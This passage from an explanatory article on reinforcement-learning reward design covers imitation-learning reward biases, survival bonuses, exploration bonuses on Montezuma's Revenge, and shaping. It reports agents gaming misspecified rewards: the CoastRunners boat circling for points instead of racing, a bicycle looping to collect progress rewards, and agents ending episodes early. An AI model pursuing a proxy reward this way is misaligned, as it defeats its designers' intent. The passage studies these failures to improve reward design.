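The threshold depends on the loop. If the agent must take m unrewarded steps for each rewarded one, the condition becomes γ^m + γ^(m+1) ≥ 1.

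| Unpaid steps per paid step | Looping is at least as good from |
|---|---|
| 0 | any γ |
| 1 | γ = 0.618 |
| 2 | γ = 0.755 |
| 5 | γ = 0.881 |
| 10 | γ = 0.936 |

The published figure is therefore right for a loop of one unrewarded and one rewarded step, but not for every loop. It is also too high when a single unrewarded step sends the agent back to the start of a long path, because the agent can then take many rewarded steps in a row and the threshold falls towards 0.5. At γ = 0.99, a common choice, looping is still the better choice even with 68 unrewarded steps for each rewarded one, so the exact threshold rarely matters in practice.

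A real discriminator keeps learning, but looping can still earn the agent a higher return than finishing directly. Kostrikov and colleagues give an example with two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal, while the agent returns to the first state once before finishing. A discriminator fully trained on these two routes gives a reward of 0.69 for the step from the first state to the second, 1.10 for the step to the goal and zero for the step back. At γ = 0.99, the expert's route has a return of 1.78 and the agent's has 2.44.

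If the agent looped forever, the discriminator would learn that only the expert takes the final step, and the reward for that step would keep growing. But looping from the second state gives a return of 34.5 at this discount factor. The reward for the final step would reach that value only if 1 − D fell to about 10⁻¹⁵.

Kostrikov and colleagues saw this failure in a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block, or push one block next to another, in as few steps as possible. Trained with the always-positive reward and 600 human demonstrations, the arm failed completely. Rewards for progress can similarly lead an agent to repeat actions in a loop, as in the boat-racing game CoastRunners.

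### Giving the end of an episode a value

Both kinds of bias arise because the agent receives zero reward after an episode ends, which is worse than a positive reward and better than a negative one, regardless of what the expert did.

Kostrikov and colleagues solve this by having the discriminator also assign a reward to the end of an episode. After its last step, the agent enters an absorbing state, which it can never leave, and an extra input to the discriminator indicates that the episode is over. If the discriminator gives a reward of r_end for each step there, ending the episode adds γr_end/(1 − γ) to the reward for the last step. With r_end at 0.69 and γ = 0.99, this comes to 68.6, about twice what the agent could get by looping in the three-state example. If the expert is a walker that never falls, the discriminator learns that endings are a sign of the agent and gives little reward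 for them. With the absorbing state added, the robot arm quickly learned from the human demonstrations.

By the same reasoning, Humanoid's hand-written survival bonus would be neutral if the simulator gave it a reward of 495 at the moment it fell. Every policy would then get the same 500 from the bonus, and only movement would affect the ranking. Subtracting the bonus, as Mania and colleagues did, is simpler and gives the same ranking.

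Jena and colleagues object that one absorbing state can't distinguish a good ending from a bad one. In one of their mazes, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red door counts as success. Their version of the absorbing-state method converged to poor policies in mazes like this one. The method also requires access to the simulator's code, which isn't always available.

The proposed replacement is a neutral reward, log D − log(1 − D), which is positive when the discriminator's output D is above 0.5 and negative when it is below. If a perfect discriminator gives R for expert actions and −R for others, an agent that loops one step from the goal gets a return of −R/(1 + γ), while one that finishes gets R. In the mazes with wrong exits, the neutral reward did better than the alternatives, although each result is an average of only three runs.

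Their argument assumes an agent that already follows the expert almost perfectly. An agent early in training gets negative rewards on most steps. If a walker gets −R on every step and γ = 0.99, its discounted loss is 39.5R if it stays upright for 50 steps but only R if it falls immediately. Kostrikov and colleagues had already warned that agents trained with this reward often end episodes early.

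*Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang, 2021) tested eight reward formulas on six control tasks. The table shows five of the formulas, with scores scaled so that 1 is about the expert's level.

| Reward | Ant | Hopper | Walker2d | BipedalWalker | HalfCheetah | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D), always positive | 1.10 | 1.01 | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.10 | 0.91 |
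| D, from 0 to 1 | 1.11 | 1.01 | 1.08 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| e^D, from 1 to 2.7 | −0.01 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.70 | 1.11 | 0.91 |
| log D − log(1 − D), neutral | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 1.11 | 0.91 |
| log D, always negative | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 1.10 | 0.89 |

In HalfCheetah and Reacher, where the agent can't end an episode early, every formula works. In the other four tasks, a fall ends the episode, and the neutral and negative rewards fail or do badly. The poor results for e^D resemble those for Reda and colleagues' bonus of 5. The e^D reward is at least 1 even for behaviour that looks nothing like the expert's, and Wang suspects that this damages early training.

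Kostrikov and colleagues found that an always-positive reward failed on tasks that the agent was supposed to finish quickly. Wang presents the reward's success as conflicting with that finding, but most of Wang's tasks are about keeping a robot moving. Someone choosing a reward for imitation still has to know whether the agent should finish quickly or keep going.

### Survival bonuses in current simulators

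Humanoid training still uses survival bonuses. *HuMBLE* (2026) gives its robot a constant positive reward on each step to discourage early endings and to keep the total reward positive. Humanoid rewards usually include several penalties, such as one for wasted energy. If these penalties are larger than the robot's other rewards early in training, each additional step lowers its return, and it does best by falling immediately.

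The bonus is also standard in simulation software. The *Rewards* page of mjlab's documentation uses an "alive" reward with a weight of 1 as an example. Nvidia's Isaac Lab has ready-made functions for staying alive and for ending an episode (*Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.rewards*). *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (2025) reprints the Humanoid code from Isaac Lab's predecessor, Isaac Gym, which includes both a reward for time spent alive and a penalty for falling.

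Some designers penalize falls. Modulabs' *H1 RewardsCfg 설정* reproduces Isaac Lab's settings for the H1 humanoid, which give termination a weight of −200 and following the commanded speed a weight of 1. One fall therefore cancels the reward from 200 steps of perfect speed tracking. Like the bonus of 5, a penalty this large can make standing still safer than a clumsy first step. However, the H1 is told how fast to move, so it loses tracking reward if it stands still when it should be walking.

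The simulator also needs a rule for deciding whether a robot has fallen, often a minimum height. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* advises users to set the acceptable height range for each robot. *PhySA* (2026) reports that researchers reused the setting from the current version of Humanoid, which gives the bonus when the torso is at least 1.1 metres above the ground. Their robot, a Unitree G1, stands at 0.793 metres, so it never received the bonus and got −10 on every step instead. With the threshold lowered to 0.61 metres, it received the bonus 94.1% of the time.

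## Montezuma's Revenge: a game that pays nothing for long stretches

The standard test of exploration under a sparse reward is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari 2600 game in which an explorer searches a pyramid for treasure. The first of its three levels has 24 rooms full of traps. Burda, Edwards and colleagues note in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) that even a perfect player goes hundreds of steps between some rewards.

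### The first room

The explorer starts on a ledge near the top of the first room. To reach the key, the explorer has to go down one ladder, across to a second, down to the floor, past a rolling skull and up a third ladder, and then go all the way back to open one of two doors. *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the rewards as 100 points for the key and 300 for the door. Nothing before the key earns any points, and losing a life doesn't deduct any.

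The agent receives a constant reward of zero until the explorer first reaches the key. The same happens in a maze that rewards the agent only at the goal, where random search can take exponentially long.

DQN, an early deep Q-learning method, had already learned to play many other Atari games well, but *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) lists its average score on Montezuma's Revenge as 0.02 points. After 50 million frames, the paper's DQN agent had reached two of the 24 rooms. Bellemare and colleagues also tried optimistic starting values, which did no better on this game.

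The early agents probably scored so low both because they were unlucky and because they learned too little from their rare successes. According to Burda and colleagues, an agent that acts at random finds the key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million. A typical training run of 200 million frames is 50 million steps, because the agent chooses an action every four frames, so random play would reach the key about a hundred times in a run. Later agents averaged about 2,500 points without any special exploration method.

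### A bonus for rarely visited states

With a count-based bonus, the agent gets an extra reward of β/√N each time it enters a state, where N is the number of times it has visited that state so far and β scales the bonus. Because Q-values include later rewards, a bonus in a rarely visited room also raises the Q-values of the actions that lead there.

The bonus uses a square root because the error in an average of N noisy samples shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The bonus therefore roughly tracks how much the agent still has to learn about a state. Bellemare and colleagues cite a proof that a bonus that shrinks as fast as 1/N can't guarantee near-optimal behaviour, because the agent explores too little. A 1/N bonus also did poorly in their Atari tests.

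The bonus has to fade because, if it stayed the same in every state, it would add a constant to every reward and have no effect on what the agent does. If it remained high in only a few states, the agent could stay in them instead of playing the game. With β = 1, an agent that visits one state 10,000 times collects a total bonus of about 199, while one that visits 10,000 different states collects 10,000. Once all the states are familiar, the bonus is close to zero everywhere and the agent is again maximizing the game's score.

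### Pseudo-counts for images

Exact counts are of little use for game screens. If the skull is one pixel further left, the image is new, so almost every count would be 1 and the bonus would be constant again.

Bellemare and colleagues replaced the counts with pseudo-counts. These come from a density model, which estimates the probability of an image from the images so far. Let ρ be the model's probability for an image before it trains on that image, and ρ′ its probability just afterwards. If the model were simply keeping a tally, these would be N/n and (N + 1)/(n + 1), where n is the total number of images. Solving the two equations for N gives

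N = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ).

The pseudo-count is 2 if training on the image once more raises its probability from 0.02 to 0.0297, and 196 if the probability rises only to 0.0201. Training on one image also changes the probabilities of similar images, so a familiar room with the skull in a new place still has a high pseudo-count.

*Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) points out that the model must learn more slowly over time for the bonus to fade. If each new image moved the model's probabilities by a fixed fraction α, the pseudo-count would be ρ(1 − α)/α. With α = 0.01, this can't exceed 99 however often the agent sees the image, so the bonus would never fall below about a tenth of β.

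Bellemare and colleagues used a bonus of 0.05/√(N + 0.01), which is 0.5 for a completely new image and about 0.05 at a pseudo-count of 1. After 50 million frames, a DQN agent with this bonus had reached 15 rooms and was averaging 2,461 points. After 100 million frames it averaged 3,439, and one run consistently scored 6,600. The agent also learned partly from the actual returns of its games. Without these returns, it still explored far more than plain DQN, but its value estimates deteriorated and its score soon fell.

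They also added the bonus to A3C, an algorithm that trains a policy directly. With the bonus, A3C averaged 1,127 points when episodes lasted until the explorer lost every life, but only 143 when episodes ended after each lost life. Ending an episode cuts off all later bonuses, which probably made the agent too cautious to attempt a difficult jump.

### Bonuses for prediction errors

A program can also measure novelty by how badly it predicts what happens next. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) describes how this can go wrong when an agent watches leaves move in a breeze. If the program had to predict every pixel, its errors would stay high and the agent would keep earning a bonus for watching the leaves, which have no effect on it.

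Pathak and colleagues therefore trained one network to work out which action the agent had taken between two successive images. The network has no reason to represent the leaves, because they don't help it identify the action. Another network then predicts the first network's features φ for the next image, and the bonus is

(η/2)‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖².

Here φ̂(s′) is the prediction, φ(s′) is the actual result, and η sets the size of the bonus. The double bars with the 2 mean the sum of the squared differences. The predicting network trains on the agent's own steps, so both its errors and the bonus get smaller in places the agent has visited often.

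They tested this in a nine-room maze from the game Doom, where the only reward was for finding a vest. The best route from the farthest room took about 350 steps. They report that the bonus was crucial to solving the task when rewards were sparse. Another agent, rewarded only with the bonus, learned to cross a significant part of the first level of Super Mario Bros.

### Random network distillation

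Burda and colleagues chose a simpler thing to predict. Random network distillation (RND) uses two networks that both take the current image x as input. The first, f, has random weights that never change. Its outputs mean nothing, but they are always the same for the same image. The second, f̂, learns to reproduce those outputs on the images the agent encounters. The bonus is the remaining error:

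‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖².

The error is small for images like those the second network has trained on and larger for unfamiliar ones, so the bonus fades with experience. In principle, the second network could learn to copy the first for every possible image, which would remove the bonus even from places the agent had never visited. Burda and colleagues tested for this with handwritten digits. The error on a given digit fell as they added examples of it to the training data, which suggests that the second network wasn't learning to copy the first everywhere.

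An exploration bonus is never negative, so it can also reward the agent for staying alive. If the return stops at the end of a game, an agent that dies loses the bonus for everything it might still have discovered. Burda and colleagues instead let the return from the bonus continue into the next game. They still calculated the return from points within a single game, because otherwise the agent could collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat. The agent estimated the two returns separately and added the estimates.

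An agent trained only on the bonus, with no reward for points, consistently found more than half of the rooms. In the best setting, four of its five runs reached a return of 6,700 points at some stage. When trained on both points and the bonus, the agent averaged 8,152 points after 1.97 billion frames, or more than a year of continuous play.

| Agent | Training frames | Average score |
|---|---|---|
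| DQN, no bonus | 200 million | 0.02 |
| DQN, pseudo-count bonus | 100 million | 3,439 |
| PPO, no bonus | 1.97 billion | 2,497 |
| PPO, bonus for errors in predicting the next image's features | 1.97 billion | 400 |
| PPO, RND bonus | 1.97 billion | 8,152 |
| Average human player | – | 4,753 |

RND had about 20 times as much training as the pseudo-count agent, so the table doesn't show which bonus makes better use of each frame. Training on 1,024 copies of the game at once raised RND's average score to 10,070. In a smaller experiment, one run visited all 24 rooms and completed the level once.

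RND agents rarely learned to save keys. The level has four keys for six doors, and each key opens any door but works only once. The last room is behind two locked doors, so the agent has to leave two easier doors shut even though opening them would earn points immediately. Burda and colleagues concluded that the agent got too little incentive from the bonus to do this and succeeded only occasionally by chance.

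### The noisy TV

A bonus for prediction errors fades only if the agent's surroundings are predictable. Suppose a television shows a black or white screen at random at every step, coded as 0 and 1. The best prediction is 0.5, which always leaves a squared error of 0.25. If that error is the bonus, the agent gets a constant reward for staying in front of the television. With γ = 0.99, staying forever has a return of 25, far more than a single reward of 1 for reaching a goal.

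Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, and *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces it to work from 1991. In the best-known experiment, from *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues used a nine-room maze with a reward of 1 in the room farthest from the start. An agent without a bonus never found the goal, while agents with a prediction-error bonus usually learned to reach it every time.

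The researchers then added a television to the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning became drastically slower, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently if trained for long enough. They had built the maze because they hadn't seen the problem in their experiments on ordinary games.

The same problem appeared in Montezuma's Revenge soon afterwards, when the RND researchers tested a bonus for errors in predicting the next image's features. To stop agents from memorizing a fixed series of moves, they used sticky actions, where the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. An agent at the edge of a room then can't predict whether its next step will take it across, so it keeps earning the bonus there. The agent with this bonus went back and forth between two rooms. It averaged 400 points, the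 value of the first key and door, and did much worse than the agent with no bonus.

Pathak and colleagues' features exclude noise unrelated to the agent's actions. They don't help if the agent has a remote control, because its actions then affect the noise. The maze experiment included agents that used these features.

RND doesn't have to predict the next image, because its second network predicts a fixed function of the current image. If there were only two possible screens, the network would soon learn both and the bonus would disappear. White noise is harder because almost every screen is new. Simple counting fails for the same reason. In *Beyond Surprise* (2023), an agent in a 3D maze could watch television at any time, and the television produced RND's highest bonuses.

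*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) reports that an RND agent spent two to four times as long in a noisy room as an agent trained to reach a particular goal. The noise lowered RND's success rate by about 11%, compared with 8% for the other agent. The test was mild because the noise was a random number from 0 to 11, and an agent can eventually become familiar with all those values.

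An older remedy rewards learning progress, the fall in the prediction error rather than the error itself. With the black-and-white television, the error falls to 0.25 and stays there, so the bonus stops. Progress is hard to measure with large networks, and in 2017 Pathak and colleagues knew of no practical way to do it. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) proposes a method and reports that its agent began to score on Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, while RND needed 50 million.

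Other methods estimate how much of the error is due to noise and subtract it. *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018) instead compares each image with a memory of the current episode and rewards only those that would take many steps to reach. Changing the channel takes one step, so the agent gets no reward for it. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) uses the outcome of each step to separate what the agent could have predicted from what it couldn't. In its maze tests, the method explored well under several kinds of noise, including one that greatly harmed RND.

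### Go-Explore

Even without noise, a fading bonus can leave the agent with no reason to return to a promising place. Once the rooms on the way are familiar, the agent gets little bonus for passing through them again, and further training may change the policy that used to reach that place.

*Go-Explore* (2019) keeps a record of the places the agent has reached instead of adding a bonus reward for them. The program groups similar images into cells and saves the state of the game the first time it reaches each cell. It then repeatedly picks a promising cell, restores the saved game and takes random actions from there. After the search, it trains a policy to follow the best route reliably.

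Suppose a route has ten obstacles, and random actions get past each one about one time in ten. An agent that always starts from the beginning completes the route about once in 10 billion attempts. If it can restart just after the last obstacle it passed, it needs about ten attempts per obstacle, or about 100 in total.

Go-Explore scored over 43,000 points without any special knowledge of the game, almost four times the previous best. With such knowledge, it averaged over 650,000. A later paper, *First return, then explore* (2020), reports scores well above the human record of 1.2 million.

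Critics objected that these results relied on the simulator. Restoring a saved game meant the agent didn't have to play its way back to a point it had already reached, and the search used a deterministic version of the game, so a route that had worked once would work again. A physical robot can't use either shortcut.

The researchers answered that many applications already train in simulators, so the search may use any feature of the simulator, provided the final policy works without it. They also built a version that returns to stored places by following a learned policy instead of restoring a saved game. Losing a life does not reduce the score, so this version learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards or return to a room's entrance faster. It often reached the treasure room with no lives left, and a bug in the game then prevented it from moving on to the next level. The researchers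 therefore ended each episode at the first death.

The learned-return version shows that the idea doesn't require saved games. But scores from the version that restores them aren't directly comparable with RND's, because RND has to play from the start each time.

### Do bonuses help in other games?

Researchers often changed the learning algorithm, the training budget and the game's settings along with the bonus, so it was hard to tell what had raised the scores. In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (2021), Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues compared the bonuses under the same conditions. They added each one to Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, and trained each resulting agent for 200 million frames with sticky actions.

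On Montezuma's Revenge, RND and two kinds of pseudo-count all averaged close to 5,000 points, well above ε-greedy exploration. Pathak and colleagues' bonus gave only a small improvement. RND did no better than the older pseudo-counts, which suggests much of its earlier lead came from the learning algorithm or longer training.

The advantage mostly disappeared in other games. On six other Atari games with sparse rewards, the bonuses did about as well as ε-greedy, though ε-greedy clearly beat them all on Gravitar. Across 60 games, the bonuses helped in a few and hurt about as much in others.

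Ali Taïga and colleagues then tested two possible explanations. One was that researchers usually tune bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge, so they retuned RND and one kind of pseudo-count on five easier games. Scores rose on some of those games, but neither bonus did better than ε-greedy overall. The other was that training might have been too short. They extended it to a billion frames on the sparse-reward games, and none of the methods benefited.

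This is strong evidence against judging an exploration method by one game, but it doesn't show that bonuses are useless. The researchers left out other parts of the original methods, such as RND's separate returns for points and novelty. Rainbow is also a Q-learning agent, and a positive bonus can discourage exploration in such agents. Better learning algorithms had also made some of the other games easier. Those games were classed as hard because DQN with ε-greedy exploration failed on them, but Rainbow often didn't.

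### Sparse rewards in 2025 and 2026

Montezuma's Revenge is still the usual example of a sparse reward, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) uses it as one. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* says most bonus methods fail to score in it. Some researchers use only part of the game. *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* tests its agent in the first room, with a hand-written list of five facts to track, such as which ladder the explorer is on and whether he has the key.

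The largest recent improvement comes from *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026). Like Go-Explore, its method searches from saved states before it trains a policy. It runs many copies of the game at once, and each copy usually repeats one random action for 3 to 20 steps. If a copy loses a life, the program replaces it with a duplicate of the surviving copy that has the most points. When points are tied, as they are for long stretches of this game, it picks the copy with the highest RND error.

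The program therefore uses RND's error to rank places to search from, not as part of the agent's reward, so it doesn't have to keep retraining a policy as the error fades. The search still needs the error and failed when the researchers removed it.

After 400 million frames per search, the best routes averaged 98,249 points. The researchers then trained policies on these routes, starting near the end of each one and moving the starting point back as the policy improved. The finished policies averaged 196,312 points with sticky actions, and the worst of ten training runs averaged 130,501. For comparison, the researchers list scores of 43,791 for Go-Explore without knowledge of the game and about 14,500 for the method from *Curiosity in Hindsight*, the highest among the bonus-trained agents they compared.

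These comparison scores come from the original papers, so training budgets and other conditions differ. Training the final policies took far more frames than the search. The researchers also helped the search by adding a rule to stop it from exploiting a newly discovered bug in the game.

Unlike Go-Explore, the method doesn't need a deterministic game or hand-designed cells. It also worked in Pitfall!, another Atari game with very sparse rewards, where its policies averaged 101,972 points, compared with −3 for RND. In simulated tasks where a robot hand had to open a door, use a hammer or move a ball, the final policies succeeded at least 95% of the time. The researchers made the rewards in these tasks less sparse during the search by adding one for first touching the door handle, hammer or ball.

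The method still needs to restore saved states. Mhammedi and Cohan accept that this is often impractical on physical machines, but point out that much reinforcement learning already takes place in simulation. They add that it is especially easy with a language model, which only needs the earlier text restored. Noise also remains a problem. RND can keep giving high scores to random images, so a search that uses those scores to break ties could keep returning to them.

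## CoastRunners: a boat that circles for points instead of racing

In CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, an agent can collect plenty of rewards without racing, whereas Montezuma's Revenge gives an agent too few rewards to learn from. Players are supposed to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but they earn points by hitting targets along the route. The game gives no direct reward for progress round the course.

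OpenAI included CoastRunners in an internal test of racing skill, assuming that the score would reflect how well an agent raced. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) reports that the agent instead found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It kept circling rather than finish the race. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way on the track, it scored 20% more than human players on average, and more than a boat could score by completing the course normally.

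So circling earned more reward than racing. An agent that knew every route through the game would probably have circled too, so more exploration would not have helped. OpenAI suggested having the agent learn from human ratings of whole episodes, experience from many similar games, or demonstrations by people, nearly all of whom try to finish the race.

But a steady reward can also keep an agent in a loop when finishing would give it more reward, which is a failure of exploration. In its account, OpenAI doesn't say whether the boat ever finished a race in training, so it's unclear how much poor exploration contributed to the circling.

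### What it costs to leave a loop

Suppose a boat can circle forever and earn 3 on every tenth step. It could also sail to the finish, which takes 60 steps, earns nothing on the way and gives 100 on arrival, when the episode ends. At the start of a lap, the two plans are worth

- circling: 3γ⁹/(1 − γ¹⁰)
- finishing: 100γ⁵⁹

| Discount factor γ | Circling | Finishing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.78 | 0.20 |
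| 0.95 | 4.71 | 4.85 |
| 0.99 | 28.7 | 55.3 |
| 0.999 | 298.7 | 94.3 |

Finishing is better only when γ is between about 0.95 and 0.996. At lower values the finish is too far away to count for much, and at higher values the small rewards from the loop add up to more than 100. Raising γ therefore doesn't reliably get an agent out of a loop. Without discounting, and with a limit of 1,000 steps, circling earns 300.

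At γ = 0.99 the boat should finish the race, but it first has to find the way. Suppose a trip out of the loop reaches the finish with probability p, and otherwise returns the boat to the loop after 60 steps with no reward. A failed trip is worth 15.7, the discounted value of going back to circling, which is 13 less than staying in the loop. Within the episode, the expected return from a trip matches or exceeds that of staying only if p is at least 0.33.

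A planner with many episodes ahead would accept much worse odds. If p is 0.01 and the boat makes one trip per episode, it fails 99 times on average before it succeeds, and these failures reduce its total return by about 1,285. After that, it earns an extra 26.6 in each episode in which it uses the route, so it recovers the loss in about 48 episodes. An ordinary learner doesn't make this calculation; it learns only from the returns it gets, and leaving the loop lowers them 99 times out of 100.

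The boat's estimates don't help it along the way either. Thirty steps out, the best plan it has found is to turn back, which is worth 21.2. Going on to the finish is worth 74.7 from there, but the boat has never reached it. With the dense reward, a failed trip forfeits the points the boat would have earned by circling. If the targets gave no points, it would forfeit nothing. Optimistic starting estimates could still get the boat to stop circling, but they would have to be higher than the value of circling, just as in the corridor with a reward of 1 at one end and 10 at the other.

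### The bicycle that rode in circles

An agent can also collect reward by looping when the reward is for progress towards the right goal. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) used Sarsa(λ), a relative of Q-learning, to train an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a target. The target was too distant to find by chance, so they added rewards for moving towards it (reward shaping). The agent learned to ride in a loop and collect those rewards repeatedly.

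If the bicycle earns a reward of 1 for each metre it moves closer to the goal and loses nothing for moving away, it can collect reward by riding in circles. Far from the goal, a circle 10 metres across takes it about 10 metres closer on one half of the lap and 10 metres back on the other, so it earns about 10 per lap and ends up where it started. With a penalty of 1 for each metre it moves away, the net reward for the lap would be zero.

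Today's bicycle controllers can avoid this problem with a different reward. *CycleRL* (2026) rewards its agent for matching a commanded speed and heading, so a bicycle that circles when told to go straight loses reward. It gives the speed and heading rewards more weight than the survival bonus, to keep the agent from learning to stand still.

### Dead ends close to the goal

Neither the boat's reward nor the bicycle's was highest for the behavior the designers wanted. Even a reward that is highest for the intended behavior can leave a search stuck before it finds that behavior. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) tested this with a simulated robot that had to cross a maze in a fixed time. They used evolution, in which a program repeatedly copies and alters the neural networks with the highest scores. The score was a constant minus the robot's distance from the goal at the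 end of its run, so reaching the goal gave the highest possible score.

The mazes had dead ends that ran close to the goal. Suppose a robot stops in one of these dead ends, 10 units from the goal. With a changed network, the robot might take the first half of the correct route and stop 40 units from the goal. Its score would be 30 lower, so the program would be likely to discard that network. Lehman and Stanley call a task like this deceptive.

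In the alternative they proposed, novelty search, the program ignores the goal and scores each robot by how far its final position is from those of other robots:

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

Here x is the robot's final position, and μ₁ to μₖ are the k nearest final positions in the current population and in an archive of earlier unusual ones. The distance measure was the squared straight-line distance. Finishing in the dead end scores well at first, but the score falls as more robots finish there. A comparison version gave every robot a random score.

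| Runs that solved the maze | Distance score | Novelty score | Random score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard maze | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard maze with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | – |

Search using the distance score solved the medium maze every time, while search using random scores solved it about half the time. But the distance score required 56,334 robot runs on average, compared with 18,274 for novelty search. In the hard maze, the distance score was no better than random scores. Novelty search needed 35,109 robot runs there when it succeeded.

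The third row shows how much novelty search relied on the walls. Once the robot could leave the maze, it could always reach a new position by crossing empty ground, so learning to steer round obstacles no longer gave it an advantage. Comparing final positions also helped, since the goal was itself a position. Lehman and Stanley don't claim that the method solves every hard task, though they also report that it evolved two-legged robots that walked significantly further than those evolved for distance.

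Evolution compares whole runs and doesn't estimate the value of single actions, so these numbers don't apply directly to reinforcement learning. But the same trap occurs there. The mouse that Matignon and colleagues trained with Q-learning got stuck in dead ends near the cheese when its penalty depended on its distance from the cheese.

### A shaping reward that cancels out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to reward progress without making loops profitable. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is higher for more promising states. For a move from s to s′, the agent receives an extra reward of

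F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Along a path from s₀ to sₙ, the discounted extra rewards are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only the first and last remain. Without discounting, a loop that returns to s₀ earns Φ(s₀) − Φ(s₀) = 0. In an endless task with discounting, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero if the potentials are bounded, leaving −Φ(s₀). The agent gets that amount whatever it does, so shaping doesn't change which policy is best.

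With discounting, a single lap can still earn a positive shaping reward. If Φ(s₀) is −10 and γ is 0.99, a ten-step lap earns about 0.96. But an agent that starts at s₀ gets a total of 10 from the shaping whether it circles, stands still or does the task, so circling gives it no advantage.

Two earlier examples are cases of this formula. The can robot's varying rewards, which gave it a return of −1 whatever it did, come from a potential of 1 for a high charge and 0 for a low one, with γ = 0.9. Adding a constant to every reward in an endless task is shaping with the same potential in every state. At γ = 0.99, a potential of 50 adds 0.99 × 50 − 50 = −0.5 to the reward at each step, which is the shift that helped DQN in the mazes.

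*Policy invariance under reward transformations* proves that the converse also holds. Any other change, except multiplying all rewards by a positive number, can make a worse policy look best in some task, unless the designer knows more about how the task works. More changes are safe for a particular task, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) derives the full set.

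DeepMind (2020) presents CoastRunners as a case where a shaping reward for hitting blocks changed the best policy. If so, the remedy would be to base the shaping reward on a potential equal to the boat's progress along the course. Hitting the same target again would then earn nothing, and going backwards would subtract as much reward as going forwards had added. In OpenAI's account, though, the points were the game's own score, not an aid added to a reward for finishing. Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy of the original reward, so it can't help until the designer supplies a reward for finishing the race.

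### The link to starting estimates

Although shaping leaves the best policy alone, it does change what the agent tries first. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two Q-learning agents with tables of estimates. One starts with estimates Q₀(s, a) and receives the shaping reward. The other receives no shaping, but starts with

Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s).

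If both agents have the same experience, every update changes their estimates by the same amount. The difference between their tables stays at Φ(s), which is equal for all actions in a state, so both agents rank the actions identically. Greedy and ε-greedy agents therefore behave the same under either method. For agents that use a table, Wiewiora recommends setting the starting estimates directly and skipping the shaping rewards.

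The equivalence also means that a badly chosen potential has the same effect as pessimistic starting estimates. Suppose an agent is 10 steps from a goal that gives a reward of 1, with γ = 0.99 and a potential of minus the distance to the goal. If its first action is to bump into a wall, it stays where it is and earns 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = 0.1. With starting estimates of zero, a greedy agent will then bump into the wall forever. Its estimate for bumping into the wall climbs towards 10, while its estimate for the first step towards the goal stays at zero, even though walking to the goal is worth 10.9. In Wiewiora's version, the agent starts with estimates of −10 in a place where the true value of the best action is 0.91.

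Raising every potential by 20 solves this. The potentials still differ by the same amounts, but bumping into the wall now earns 0.99 × 10 − 10 = −0.1, so the agent tries something else. The guarantee about the best policy therefore gives little indication of how soon the agent will find it, and Wiewiora warns designers to choose the potential carefully.

The ideal potential for each state would be the return of the best policy from that state. All actions would then start at the value of the best one, and in a deterministic task, trying a worse action once would lower its estimate below that value. But a designer who already knew these returns would have little need to train the agent.

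If an episode ends in state sₙ, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) doesn't shrink to zero, so the agent can gain by ending the episode where the potential is high. For example, a boat rewarded for progress could gain by crashing late in the course. Setting the potential to zero at the end of every episode removes this incentive.

Some advice is also hard to write as a potential, which assigns a number to each state. In MountainCar, the car's height is an obvious choice, but "push left when the pole leans left" is about an action, so a potential can't express it without losing information. Researchers have since developed ways to convert any extra reward into a potential-based one, though these make the learner more complicated.

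According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, several studies found that potential-based shaping sped up learning, but mostly in grid mazes and other small tasks. Most successful robots learned from simpler rewards, which lack potential-based shaping's guarantee that the best policy stays the same. Their designers rely on watching the result and adjusting the reward weights.

### Dense and sparse rewards on the same task

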